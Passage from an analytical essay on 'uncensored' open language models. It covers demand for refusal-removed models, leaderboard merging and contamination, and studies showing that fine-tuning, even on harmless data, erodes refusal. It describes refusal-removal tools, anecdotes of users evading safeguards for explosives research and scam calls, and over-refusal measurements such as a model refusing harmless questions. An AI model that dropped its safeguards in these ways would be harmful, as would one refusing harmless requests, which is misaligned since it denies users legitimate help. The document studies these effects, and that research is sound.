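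Whether this shows demand for harmful help depends largely on how one classifies sexual content. Many people would consider explicit fiction about adults harmless, though some chatbots refuse to write it. But the researchers also found role-play that sexualized children, which is harmful by any reasonable standard, and their categories don't separate it from fiction about adults. The largest category is even less informative, since a model described only as "uncensored" could appeal equally to a nurse with a medical question and to someone planning a poisoning.

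Software built on these models is a better guide to what people do with them. 10a Labs used an AI classifier to sort 1,643 such applications on GitHub. General chatbots made up 37%, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs each made up 16%. 10a Labs classed 411 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. It classed the other 75% as ambiguous because they could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes.

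No applications were classed as harmless, although some probably are. Someone summarizing thousands of court records, for instance, may choose an uncensored model just so that it doesn't stop at a description of a murder. But some people will use an ambiguous chatbot to plan crimes. The 25% therefore measures what the makers of these applications intended, as far as a classifier could tell, not the share of requests that are harmful.

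Only 92 of the applications, or about 6%, were for sexual role-play or storytelling, compared with roughly 30% of models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* for role-play alone. People who want to role-play can use an existing chat program and have no reason to publish code, so counts on GitHub leave out many private users and give more weight to programmers, including those who write hacking tools. Most of the applications also seem to have attracted little attention. Together they had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes), an average of around seven each.

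Some people pay for uncensored models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* identified 52 web services that used them. One reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. But the study also counts models that were never aligned, so not all of these services used a model whose refusals had been removed. Sokhansanj found that only one of 529 models on OpenRouter was uncensored. This suggests that developers who rent models had little interest in uncensored ones, although hosting companies may also avoid them to protect their reputations.

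Some users want help with harmful requests. According to an NPR report carried by WYSU, someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. On a cybercrime forum, someone recommended a refusal-removal tool to a user who wanted to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls. We can't tell from these anecdotes how common such users are, because nobody sees most of the requests.

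### The case for publishing such models, and the reply

The developer of one automated tool for removing refusals told NPR that AI is a system for processing and retrieving information, much like a search engine. On this view, AI models will have some criminal users, as any useful tool does. He also objects to a few large companies deciding what is acceptable, which he says creates a "stifling intellectual climate". He argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, existing power structures will become permanent.

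Others defend particular uses. Nous wants models that can play characters in fiction, and security researchers need to study attacks. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, told NPR that police might use an altered model to simulate terrorist attacks.

But Hunter also worries about these models. In his experience, some of them cheerfully encourage a user who plans to build a bomb, which he fears could push an isolated person further toward violence. This is a good objection to the comparison with search engines, which might return a page about explosives but don't encourage the user to build a bomb.

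The arguments from fiction and security research also don't justify removing all refusals. A novelist needs a model that will write a convincing murderer, but doesn't need one that gives working instructions for a nerve agent. Police and security researchers could get access to less restricted models after a background check, but then a company or government would decide who qualifies, which the tool's developer objects to. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether anyone can be trusted to make such decisions, and whether giving everyone unrestricted models would do more harm than leaving the decision to a few institutions.

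Autonomy is a stronger argument for letting models write explicit fiction or give blunt medical information, where the adult user bears most of the consequences, than for letting them help with bombs or scams.

### Would fewer mistaken refusals weaken the demand?

If most people who choose uncensored models are like the nurse, developers could reduce the demand by making their official models refuse fewer harmless requests. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) describe the refusal of harmless requests, or over-refusal, as a side effect of safety training. A model that learns to refuse harmful prompts also starts to refuse harmless ones that look similar. Letting the model reason before it answers helps only partly, because it often doesn't use the reasoning to work out what an ambiguous request means.

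Kim and Kumar tried to change this by rewarding a model's reasoning and its final answer separately. On harmful prompts, the model received one reward for considering harmful possibilities in its reasoning, up to a limit, and another for ending with a safe answer. On harmless prompts, it received a reward for being helpful. They report that the resulting model balanced safety and over-refusal better than the other open models of its size that they tested. It has only 1.5 billion parameters, so the method may not work as well on larger models.

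Another training method, GOAL, also reduced over-refusal. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026), human annotators found unwarranted refusals in 21.5% of answers after ordinary supervised fine-tuning and 10.0% after training with GOAL. The share of useful answers rose from 66.5% to 76.0%, so the model wasn't just replacing refusals with empty replies.

Retraining the model behind a commercial chatbot would prevent only some mistaken refusals. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. A separate filter blocked 17.4% of the prompts before the model could answer, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Some people who want fewer mistaken refusals may therefore only need an ordinary open-weight model, which they can run without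 such a filter, rather than one modified to remove refusals.

The same paper reports that leading models now get near-perfect scores on older over-refusal tests. If over-refusal were the main reason people wanted uncensored models, we might expect demand to have weakened as models improved. Instead, the number of applications using uncensored models grew through late 2025, though this may only be because those models had become much easier to run.

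Better training also can't remove demand for things that developers want their models to refuse. A chatbot that refuses the nurse's question about overdoses makes a mistake that its developer would like to fix, but one that refuses explicit role-play may be following its developer's policy. Sexual content is the most common specific use that makers of uncensored models advertise, so a policy change could affect demand more than a further reduction in mistaken refusals.

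Researchers could test this when a developer releases a new version of a model that refuses fewer harmless requests but just as many harmful ones. If people like the nurse drive the demand, refusal-removed versions of the new model should get a smaller share of the family's downloads than those of the old model did. If their share doesn't change, the demand probably comes from people who want something the developer still refuses. No published study appears to have made this comparison.

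## Did the Open LLM Leaderboard reward models that refuse less?

The Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's ranking of open models, gave almost no direct advantage to models that refuse less. Nine of its twelve tests gave models no chance to refuse, and the other three were math problems and formatting exercises. But the leaderboard may have favored low refusal indirectly, because for months hobbyists merged its top-ranked models, and each merge inherited some of the refusal behavior of the models it combined. Nobody seems to have checked whether those models refused less than others.

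### A public ranking of open models

Hugging Face launched the leaderboard in 2023 after its staff found it nearly impossible to compare published models. Developers often reported scores without the code to reproduce them, or tested their models under unusually favorable conditions. According to Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard v1*, the leaderboard put every model through the same questions in the same order. More than 2 million people visited it within ten months. Latent Space's *Benchmarks 201*, an interview with the lead maintainer, calls it the de facto standard for open models.

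In June 2024, Hugging Face replaced all six original tests. One reason was that some developers' training data had included two of them, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, according to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*. The leaderboard ranked more than 11,000 models across both versions, according to Hugging Face's *OpenEvals*. On March 14, 2025, burtenshaw posted on the site that the leaderboard was retired and recommended several narrower ones. Someone replied that independent developers now had nowhere to compare their models.

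Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation* describes the second version's tests. The table below shows which tests in each version let a model write its own answer.

| Version | Test | Subject | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ARC | Grade-school science | Fixed options |
| 1 | HellaSwag | Common sense | Fixed options |
| 1 | MMLU | 57 academic and professional subjects | Fixed options |
| 1 | TruthfulQA | Common falsehoods | Fixed options |
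| 1 | Winogrande | Common-sense reasoning | Fixed options |
| 1 | GSM8K | Grade-school math | Free text |
| 2 | IFEval | Following formatting instructions | Free text |
| 2 | BBH | Reasoning, language and world knowledge | Fixed options |
| 2 | MATH, level 5 | Competition math | Free text |
| 2 | GPQA | Graduate-level science | Fixed options |
| 2 | MuSR | Long mysteries and planning problems | Fixed options |
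| 2 | MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | Fixed options |

### Scoring a multiple-choice question

Suppose a science question in the style of ARC asks, "Which of these melts most easily?" and the options are butter, iron, glass and stone. The testing program attaches each option to the question in turn and calculates the probability that Heron, the imaginary chat model, assigns to that continuation. Heron doesn't write a reply. If the probabilities are 4% for butter, 1% for iron, 0.8% for glass and 0.2% for stone, Heron gets the question right because butter has the highest probability.

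The four options have a combined probability of only 6%, and the program ignores the continuations that make up the other 94%. Perhaps Heron misclassifies the question as dangerous and gives refusals such as "I can't help with that" a total probability of 50%. It would then refuse this question half the time in a chat, but these refusals would not lower its leaderboard score.

Suppose someone removes Heron's refusals, and the freed 50% spreads proportionally over all the other continuations. Butter rises to 8%, iron to 2%, glass to 1.6% and stone to 0.4%. Butter is still the most likely of the four, so the score doesn't change.

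When an option consists of several tokens, the program multiplies their probabilities. This puts long options at a disadvantage, so the scores for ARC and HellaSwag include a correction for length. TruthfulQA gives partial credit, equal to the true options' share of the total probability of all the options. If butter were the only true option, Heron would score 4/6 before the change and 8/12 after it, which are both 67%.

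A model therefore can't refuse even on subjects that chatbots sometimes avoid. MMLU includes questions on virology and computer security, and MuSR includes murder mysteries. A model that declines to discuss murder in a chat can still get full marks on the mysteries.

Removing refusals could still change these scores as a side effect. The example assumes that the other continuations keep their proportions, but Fafuła found that such edits can also shift a model's answers on unrelated tasks. A model with its refusals removed might therefore score slightly higher or lower than the original, but not because the leaderboard rewarded its willingness to answer.

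### Could a refusal lower the score on the other tests?

On the three tests that required free-text answers, a model that refused a question would usually get it wrong. But none of the three was designed to include harmful requests, so only mistaken refusals could lower a model's score.

Models are unlikely to refuse math problems by mistake, and on GSM8K the wording of an answer mattered more. The scoring program cut off answers at a colon, so a model that began with "Let's work this out step by step:" could be marked wrong before it had calculated anything. Hugging Face later acknowledged that this unfairly lowered the scores of many wordy models.

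Mistaken refusals are most likely to affect scores on IFEval, where models must produce things like a text that contains a certain keyword, and strict automated rules check the result. Suppose Heron would pass 80% of the prompts if it tried them all, but mistakenly refuses 2% of them. Its IFEval score would fall by about 1.6 points, and its average over the six tests by about 0.27.

That penalty is small, but small differences mattered to some competitors. A user in one of the leaderboard's discussions complained that people were publishing several versions of a model within days to gain a fraction of a point. From June 2024, such competitors had a slight incentive to remove mistaken refusals. They had no comparable incentive to make a model answer harmful requests, although removing all refusals to fix the mistaken ones also has that effect.

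### How merges filled the top ranks

The leaderboard could also affect refusal by influencing which models people copied. People used it to find models, and a maintainer said the community could adopt a top-ranked model "almost instantaneously". Some people then merged it with other high-scoring models and submitted the result.

Anyone could merge fine-tuned models that other people had spent weeks training. Around December 2023, ajibawa-2023 complained in *Request for separate Leaderboard for Merged Models* that such merges were taking the top places. But one commenter in the thread argued that merging good models with different weaknesses produces a better model, and another saw nothing wrong with building on someone else's work.

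Another thread, *Brainstorming*, opened with a complaint that models made by merging and preference optimization now held the top ranks at every size. One participant compared Mistral-7B, the base model behind many of them, with its best fine-tune on each test. The fine-tunes scored 35.3 points higher on GSM8K and 30.6 higher on TruthfulQA, but only 1.1 higher on MMLU. These gains suggest that developers were improving scores on particular tests more than the models' general ability.

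Hugging Face decided against a separate leaderboard for merges, because some were good. It added a "merge" tag and let visitors hide or show tagged models, but it relied on makers to tag their models honestly. Later, the leaderboard hid merges by default, along with deleted models and those suspected of cheating. The maker of several merges that had reached first place objected to this grouping (gate369, *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults*).

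A maintainer replied that tracing where merges came from had become almost impossible. Some were merges of merges of models that no longer existed. When models had gone through several rounds of merging and further training, their test results often didn't carry over to actual use.

Hiding merges probably weakened, but didn't eliminate, the leaderboard's influence on which merges people copied. Visitors could change the setting to show merges, and makers could leave out the tag that identified them. After the leaderboard's second version launched, fblgit gave an example in *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard* of a merge listed as an ordinary model, and said there were more in the top 50.

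### Marcoroni-7B-v3 and its descendants

The best-documented example of an unwanted trait spreading through merges involves suspected cheating on tests rather than refusal. If a model's training data included questions from the test, it can score well by remembering the answers, a problem called contamination. This can happen by accident, since people often train models on datasets they haven't inspected.

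rishiraj's *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape*, a post on the leaderboard's discussion page, concerns Marcoroni-7B-v3. Its maker had further trained a merged model descended in part from a version of una-cybertron-7b-v2. Users suspected that some model in this lineage had been trained on GSM8K questions. Hugging Face had already marked several other models as contaminated, but not Marcoroni-7B-v3, and people used it in many merges. It later disappeared from the site, but its descendants stayed on the leaderboard.

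Another user traced one line of descent from Marcoroni-7B-v3 through Marcoro14-7B-slerp, distilabeled-Marcoro14-7B-slerp and Beagle14-7B to NeuralBeagle14-7B. "Slerp" stands for spherical linear interpolation, a way of merging two models along a curve instead of taking a straight average.

Repeated merging may have done little to dilute whatever Marcoroni had contributed, because merging two models with the same contamination largely preserves it. If each merge draws equally on two parents, an ancestor's contribution halves each time only when the other parent is unrelated to that ancestor. Users also suspected contamination in UNA-TheBeagle-7b-v1, which contributed to Beagle14-7B by another route, and a maintainer said that people often merged models that had trained on almost the same data.

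Nobody in the thread proved that Marcoroni-7B-v3 was contaminated. The user fblgit, who had published una-cybertron-7b-v2, objected that a few leaked math problems couldn't explain a two-point gain on ARC, a science test, and warned that consistent enforcement would mean marking all of the top 50 models. The user mlabonne, who had made several of the merges, accepted the criticism and proposed marking all of them, including their own. They planned to rebuild their "merge pyramid" on cleaner models, though they thought the suspect merges also performed better than the uncontaminated alternatives.

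This case shows that people can spread a trait widely through merges without knowing it is there. If the suspicion was right, contamination spread because it raised the models' scores, which led people to choose them. Refusal had almost no direct effect on scores, so it could only have spread by hitchhiking. Marcoroni's refusal rate also passed to its descendants to some degree, so the merges spread low refusal if that rate was unusually low, or high refusal if it was unusually high.

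### Were the merged models really better?

If merging greatly improves models, people have a good reason to keep doing it, whatever effect that has on refusal. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) tested how much merging helps. They took four base models from the Llama and Qwen families and 12 published fine-tunes of each. They merged random selections of these fine-tunes and tested the results on 16 benchmarks, including versions of five of the leaderboard's first six tests.

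The most reliable of the six merging methods was also the oldest and simplest. Task Arithmetic subtracts the base model's parameters from each fine-tune's, which leaves only what fine-tuning changed, and adds those changes to the base model:

merged model = base model + λ × (sum of the fine-tunes' changes)

where λ sets the size of the combined change. The following are averages over the four base models:

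| Fine-tunes merged | Share that beat the base model | Average change in score, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no merging) | 25% | −1.11 |
| 2 | 49% | −0.02 |
| 4 | 88% | +0.50 |
| 12 | 100% | +1.02 |

Merging two random fine-tunes was about as likely to hurt as to help. Merging more of them helped consistently, but only by about a point. These results don't apply directly to the leaderboard, whose competitors chose high-scoring parents instead of random ones. Hitit and colleagues also didn't test SLERP, the most common method for merges involving uncensored models. A merge of merges has many ancestors even if each step combines only two models, so it might benefit as the larger merges did.

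Still, the gains on the leaderboard were much larger. A hobbyist, Phil337, wrote in reply to gate369 that a Mistral-7B fine-tune scoring 66.7 performed about as well as merges that scored around 76. This was a personal impression, but Hugging Face also warns in its documentation that merges tend to score higher than they actually perform. A real gain of a point or so from merging would explain only a small part of a nine-point lead.

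Contamination or luck could explain more of it. Suppose someone makes 20 equally good merges whose scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. On average, the highest-scoring one will score about 0.9 points above its true level, which is nearly as much as Hitit and colleagues gained by merging 12 models. People who then use that model in their own merges are partly selecting for luck.

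The merges still passed on their refusal behavior. People copy a model with an inflated score as often as one with an accurate score, as long as they believe the score. But they may stop using it sooner if it disappoints them.

### Did the top merges have ancestors that refused less?

Low refusal could have spread through the merges only if the models people chose as parents refused less than the available alternatives. There is only limited evidence that they did.

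In the thread that ajibawa-2023 started, one user recommended merging models such as Starling with models such as OpenHermes or Dolphin. Another suggested a filter for finding every descendant of dolphin-2.1-mistral-7b, for people who want an uncensored model. So at least some hobbyists thought Dolphin, a family of uncensored models, was good to use in merges. But the comments don't show how many top-ranked merges contained Dolphin, or whether those merges refused less than the others.

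*Consiglieres in the Shadow* provides more examples, though not from the top of the leaderboard. The merges it classified as uncensored combined one or more uncensored models with others. Cognitron-8B, for instance, combines two uncensored models with one known for its reasoning. Its maker seems to have wanted both low refusal and good reasoning, which makes this different from hitchhiking.

If the top merges did refuse little, the popularity of Mistral-7B may be the cause. According to Phil337, hundreds of merges based on it scored higher than much larger models. Mistral-7B-v0.1 was never aligned, so any refusals in its descendants had to come from later training. Hobbyists may have chosen it because it was good for its size and then added little refusal training, in which case low refusal would have spread without anyone removing refusals.

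Judging by its name, NeuralOmniBeagle-7B-v2 seems to be from the same family as NeuralBeagle14-7B, one of the suspected models. It answered 47.3% of the 55 harmful prompts in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, about halfway between the study's averages for censored and uncensored models. But one model isn't enough to tell whether high-ranking merges generally refused less.

A proper test should be feasible, because Hugging Face published the leaderboard's detailed results. A researcher could take 200 derivatives of Mistral-7B from the same few months, test them on the same harmful requests and look up their leaderboard scores. If the leaderboard indirectly favored low refusal, the high-scoring models should refuse less than the low-scoring ones. To see whether refusal mattered to the makers themselves, the researcher could then check whether, among models with similar scores, people more often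 merged the ones that refused less.

### How merges inherit refusal

Merging averages parameters, but that doesn't guarantee that a merge's behavior will be the average of its parents' behavior. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* gives one worked example, Konstanta-7B, which someone made by merging NeuralOmniBeagle-7B-v2 with a model called PiVoT-0.1-Evil-a:

| Model | Harmful prompts answered, out of 55 | Harmfulness of answers, from 1 to 5 |
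|---|---|---|
| PiVoT-0.1-Evil-a (parent) | 47 (85.5%) | 4.69 |
| NeuralOmniBeagle-7B-v2 (parent) | 26 (47.3%) | 3.83 |
| Konstanta-7B (merge) | 32 (58.2%) | 4.65 |

Konstanta answered far fewer prompts than its more compliant parent, PiVoT-0.1-Evil-a. It answered six more than its other parent, which could be chance with only 55 prompts. But its answers were rated almost as harmful as PiVoT-0.1-Evil-a's. In this case, the merge was closer to one parent in how often it refused and to the other in how harmful its answers were, which refusal rates alone would not show.

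On average, the merges in the study's test answered 65.8% of the prompts, and their parents answered 62.5%. This suggests that merges refuse about as often as their parents. However, the researchers drew the merges from models they had already classified as uncensored. If someone merged an uncensored model with a cautious one and the result refused most harmful requests, it would probably not have been in the sample.

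Suppose merges refuse at the average of their parents' rates. Merging a model that refuses 90% of harmful requests with one that refuses 20% would then produce one that refuses 55%. Merging would change a population's average refusal rate only through the choice of parents. If people pick parents regardless of refusal, the average stays about the same, though extreme models become rarer. In terms of the Price equation, the modification term is zero, so any systematic decline in refusal has to come from the copying term, which reflects the choice of parents and which nobody has measured.

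Research since 2024 suggests that inheritance is less regular than this. Hammoud and colleagues (2024) tested several popular merging methods in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* and found that they pass on unsafe behavior along with expertise. The subtitle implies that a single unsafe parent can do disproportionate damage. If so, merging would lower refusal even when people choose parents at random.

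But safety can also spread through merging. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) describes merging the parameter changes from safety training into models specialized in medicine and finance. The specialized models became substantially safer and lost little or none of their expertise. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Rocha and colleagues (2026) merged two fine-tunes of a small Google model, one that had learned to classify how harmful a request was and another that had learned to refuse adversarial requests. The paper's subtitle describes the outcome as refusal overwriting recognition.

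These studies used different models and methods, so their results don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that a merge of two leaderboard models could have refused more or less than the average of its parents, depending on what went into the merge.

### Breeding models for their scores

Hobbyists were already loosely breeding top-ranked models by merging them. AutoMerger, a program by mlabonne, picked high-scoring models and merged them automatically. Because the leaderboard had no refusal test, a program that relies on its ranking can't distinguish a model that refuses 90% of harmful requests from one that refuses none.

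Evolutionary merging, developed by Akiba and colleagues, is closer to deliberate breeding. It searches for the best recipe for combining a given set of models. Suppose we want to merge Heron-Story with a descendant of Heron that is good at math. The program might start with 20 different recipes for how much of each parent to use in each part of the model. It builds and scores all 20 merges, keeps the best recipes, varies them slightly and repeats. After enough rounds, the recipes produce models that do well on whatever the score measures.

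Akiba and colleagues used this to create a Japanese model that was good at math, and scored the candidates on Japanese math problems. Like the leaderboard, this test included no harmful requests, so a candidate that happened to lose most of its parent models' refusals would have scored as well as one that kept them, if both solved the same problems.

Hammoud and colleagues showed how to include safety in the score. They created two sets of examples, one of unsafe prompts with refusals as the correct answers, and one of questions from a specialist field with answers from the parent model that was most expert in it. They then used merging methods that optimize how the parent models are combined, including Akiba and colleagues', to reduce errors on both sets at once. The resulting models did well on both safety and expertise.

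This supports Boudry and Friederich's comparison with dog breeding, since the same procedure can preserve refusal or ignore it, depending on what the person merging the models scores. But the procedure helps only when that person wants a model that refuses and is willing to prepare the examples. Competitors on the leaderboard had no incentive to do this, because a model did not rank higher for keeping its parents' refusals.

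## Does refusal fall along a lineage even when nobody selects for it?

Ordinary fine-tuning often makes a model refuse fewer harmful requests, even when the training data is harmless and nobody intends this. In one laboratory study, it happened every time researchers fine-tuned a safety-trained model. The pattern is much less consistent among models published on Hugging Face. In a small sample, seven of nine ordinary fine-tunes refused fewer harmful requests than the official model they were compared with, and two refused more.

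We can test whether fine-tuning tends to change refusal in one direction by comparing each derivative with its parent, regardless of how often people copied either model. If refusal only drifts neutrally, fine-tuning should raise it about as often as it lowers it, whereas biased modification would make most derivatives refuse less than their parents.

The word "drift" is confusing here because it has several meanings. In population genetics, drift has no expected direction. AI researchers often use "safety drift" to mean a loss of safety during fine-tuning, and Laufer and colleagues call a change "drift" when it mostly goes one way. Drift in either of the last two senses is evidence of biased modification, not of neutral drift.

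### Fine-tuning on harmless data

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on around 100 harmful examples could undo a model's safety training. Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data such as Alpaca, a collection of tasks with answers, also weakened it. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues report in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (2026) that other researchers have since found the same effect in several families of open-weight models.

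Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, built their own chat models so that they could control the safety training. They taught pretrained Llama 2 models to follow instructions and gave them up to 7,700 examples of safe responses to harmful prompts. They then fine-tuned each model on harmless data, either Alpaca or 16,000 text-message conversations with summaries. An automated moderation model judged what share of each model's answers to harmful requests was unsafe:

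| Model | Safety examples | Unsafe before | Unsafe after Alpaca | Unsafe after summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 63% | 55% | 56% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,000 | 22% | 56% | 49% |
| Llama 2 7B | 5,000 | 7% | 41% | 37% |
| Llama 2 7B | 7,700 | 3% | 32% | 30% |
| Llama 2 13B | None | 71% | 50% | 85% |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,000 | 29% | 59% | 80% |
| Llama 2 13B | 5,000 | 11% | 53% | 76% |
| Llama 2 13B | 7,700 | 9% | 38% | 53% |

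Every model that had received safety training gave more unsafe answers after fine-tuning on harmless data. This was true in all 28 comparisons, which include versions with differently chosen safety examples. The comparisons involve only two model sizes and two fine-tuning datasets, so they aren't 28 independent tests, but changes in random directions would be very unlikely to produce such a uniform result.

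By contrast, harmless fine-tuning made the answers of models without safety training safer in three of four cases. The direction of change therefore seems to depend on the starting point, since a model that refuses nearly every harmful request has more refusal to lose than one that refuses few. The 7B models started with 3% to 63% unsafe answers and ended with 30% to 56%.

To study why some safety training lasts longer, Hsiung and colleagues trained some models on the safety examples most similar to the later fine-tuning data and others on the least similar. They measured similarity by comparing how a model internally represented the two sets of data. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the 7B model trained on the 5,000 most similar examples gave unsafe answers 44.7% of the time, compared with 39.7% for the one trained on the least similar examples.

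The largest such gap was 10.3 points, for 13B models fine-tuned on conversation summaries. But the more similar version was already less safe before this fine-tuning, averaging 16.7% unsafe answers compared with 10.3%, so the fine-tuning may not explain the whole gap. Similarity also matters much less than whether someone fine-tunes the model at all. Even with the least similar examples, fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the 7B model's share of unsafe answers by 33 points.

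Some harmless data did far more damage. Just 100 Alpaca examples, mostly requests for lists, raised the share of unsafe answers from 3% to 70% in the 7B model with the most safety training, while 100 deliberately harmful examples raised it to 64%. The researchers had picked a very uniform set of harmless examples because they expected it to be damaging, so typical data is probably less destructive. Still, a hobbyist who trains Heron on a small set of packing lists could remove many of its refusals without noticing.

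Adding a small number of safety examples to the training data can prevent much of this loss. When the researchers mixed in safety examples equal to 3% of the conversation data, the best-protected 7B model gave 2.7% unsafe answers instead of 29.7%. With Alpaca, the share fell only from 32.3% to 21.7%. So the fall in refusal depends partly on what people put in their training data, and a change in common practice could weaken the bias.

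According to Seth and colleagues, one explanation is that refusal depends on a small part of what a model has learned, and training for other tasks overwrites that part. They note that this is contested because another study found that the changes that make a model safer can't be cleanly separated from those that make it more capable.

### Nineteen published derivatives

Researchers' fine-tunes may not resemble what hobbyists and companies publish. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested models from Hugging Face, mainly to evaluate a patch that restores lost refusals. They first counted the derivatives of recent models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Llama-3.2-1B had the most, with 845 fine-tunes and 617 adapters in January 2026. They then selected a varied group of derivatives of popular models, favoring those with informative model cards, and did the same for two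 larger models.

The group includes derivatives of two Llama and two Qwen models. Han and Takahashi compared each derivative with the official chat version, using five sets of harmful requests. Three language models judged by majority vote whether each answer complied with the request. The score is close to a refusal rate, although one of the five sets tests whether a model obeys instructions hidden in its input. The researchers also measured how often the models refused harmless requests that sound harmful.

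They tested 20 models besides the official chat versions. One was the pretrained base model of Llama-3.2-1B, which is an ancestor of the chat version and so can't show what happens to descendants. The table shows how the other 19 differed from the official chat version, in percentage points:

| What the derivative was made for | Official model | Refusal of harmful requests | Refusal of harmless requests |
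|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary fine-tunes** | | | |
| Generating API calls | Llama 1B | −1.1 | +0.9 |
| Calling functions | Llama 1B | −5.7 | +1.7 |
| Writing code | Llama 1B | −3.1 | −12.6 |
| Assessing cyber threats | Llama 1B | −2.0 | −10.3 |
| Following instructions step by step | Llama 1B | +6.2 | +0.5 |
| Competitive programming | Qwen 1.7B | −13.5 | +9.0 |
| Using tools | Qwen 1.7B | +18.5 | +29.7 |
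| Solving coding puzzles | Llama 8B | −13.3 | −9.2 |
| Writing code, after shrinking the model | Qwen 27B | −4.1 | +2.2 |
| **Altered to refuse less, or trained on "harmful" data** | | | |
| Removing refusals | Llama 1B | −1.9 | +2.0 |
| Removing refusals | Llama 8B | +3.8 | −4.4 |
| Removing refusals | Qwen 27B | −6.4 | +5.2 |
| Answering despite safeguards | Qwen 27B | −0.3 | +7.5 |
| Changing political answers, with fewer refusals | Qwen 27B | +1.6 | −0.8 |
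| Training on "harmful" data | Qwen 1.7B | −2.7 | +18.6 |
| Training on "harmful" data | Llama 8B | +3.3 | +19.8 |
| **Guardrails, or trained on safety data** | | | |
| Conversation, using safety data | Llama 1B | −14.2 | +0.8 |
| Guardrail | Qwen 1.7B | +0.5 | +23.0 |
| Guardrail | Llama 8B | +11.9 | +9.2 |

Of the 19 derivatives, 12 refused fewer harmful requests than the official chat version and seven refused more. The nine ordinary fine-tunes are the best test of unintended change. Seven refused less and two refused more, with a median change of −3.1 points. If each fine-tune were equally likely to refuse less or more, at least seven of the nine would refuse less about 9% of the time. The result is some evidence of biased modification but doesn't rule out changes with no preferred direction.

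Many of the differences are also small. The researchers scored each model on about 1,700 harmful prompts, spread unevenly over the five sets, so chance alone could produce a difference of around four points. If we ignore changes of less than five points, three ordinary fine-tunes refused less and two refused more.

All four ordinary fine-tunes for programming refused fewer harmful requests, two of them by more than 13 points. The other five ordinary fine-tunes ranged from a loss of 5.7 points to a gain of 18.5. Training on code may be especially likely to weaken refusal, but four models are too few to establish this. One of the four also malfunctioned at times. When asked for a message encouraging teenagers to take drugs, it produced a string of punctuation marks, which the judges counted as compliance.

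### How far can we trust these measurements?

The three models whose makers had removed refusals should refuse far less, but in Han and Takahashi's test their refusal rates on harmful requests changed by only −1.9, +3.8 and −6.4 points. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, such edits raised models' rate of answering harmful prompts by over 55 points. Han and Takahashi's test may therefore miss large losses of refusal, including in the ordinary fine-tunes.

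One possible reason is that the researchers gave every model standing instructions to refuse unsafe requests. A model that no longer refuses by default might still do so when told to. Someone running the same model at home could leave those instructions out and get a different result.

The three judges also often disagreed. In a check on answers from the patched models, they all gave the same verdict only 22.4% of the time, less than the 25% expected if each had chosen between two verdicts by flipping a coin. The majority verdicts were better than this suggests, at least for some tests. A separate AI judge agreed with them on 79% of a sample from one set of harmful requests, but on only 53% of a sample of requests about hacking.

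Random errors by the judges would pull every model's score toward 50%, making real differences look smaller. They wouldn't by themselves make most derivatives seem to refuse less. But judges can also make systematic errors, such as misreading a particular model's style, and those could reverse a result.

The "harmful" label on the training data may also be misleading. In the paper's examples, the two models trained on this data usually refused harmful requests, and both refused many more harmless requests than the official models did. Perhaps the data paired harmful prompts with refusals. If so, these two models shouldn't count as deliberate attempts to reduce refusal.

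The 19 models also may not all descend from the official chat versions. The researchers measured how far the parameters in part of each Llama 1B derivative differed from those of the chat version. The model for writing code and the conversation model trained on safety data each differed by 18.3%, the same as the pretrained base model, while the other derivatives differed by less than 4%. Those two models probably descend from the base model, which had never learned to refuse reliably.

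Among the Llama 1B derivatives, the conversation model had the largest drop in refusal. It refused 14.2 points less than the official chat version, but the base model refused 17.5 points less. If the conversation model's maker started from the base model, the extra training probably raised refusal slightly.

Han and Takahashi report a mean loss of 4.9 points for the Llama 1B group, which includes the base model. Without the base model and the two models that seem to come directly from it, the mean loss is 0.9 points. The count for ordinary fine-tunes changes less, from seven of nine to six of eight.

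### Did the derivatives simply refuse less?

Fourteen of the 19 derivatives refused more harmless requests, though they should have refused fewer if fine-tuning just lowered refusal. Nine of the 12 that refused fewer harmful requests also refused more harmless ones. The derivatives may have become worse at telling the two kinds of request apart, although some of these differences could be judging errors.

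Refusal of harmful requests is an incomplete measure of improvement, because a model may also refuse more harmless ones. The tool-use model's refusal rate was 18.5 points higher than its official counterpart's on harmful requests, but also 29.7 points higher on harmless ones. Its users would probably not consider this an improvement in safety, since the model said it couldn't provide even the birthday of the cartoon character Pikachu.

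Han and Takahashi also tested requests for help with hacking and other computer misuse. Nine of the 19 derivatives were more compliant than the official versions and ten were less compliant. Among the ordinary fine-tunes, four were more compliant and five were less. These results fit the neutral account better, although the judges were least reliable on some of these requests.

By contrast, all 19 derivatives scored lower on tests of general knowledge and reasoning. A strong bias would produce a consistent pattern like this, but the refusal scores don't show one. Seth and colleagues cite another audit of published models that also found mixed results, which varied between safety tests even within one model family.

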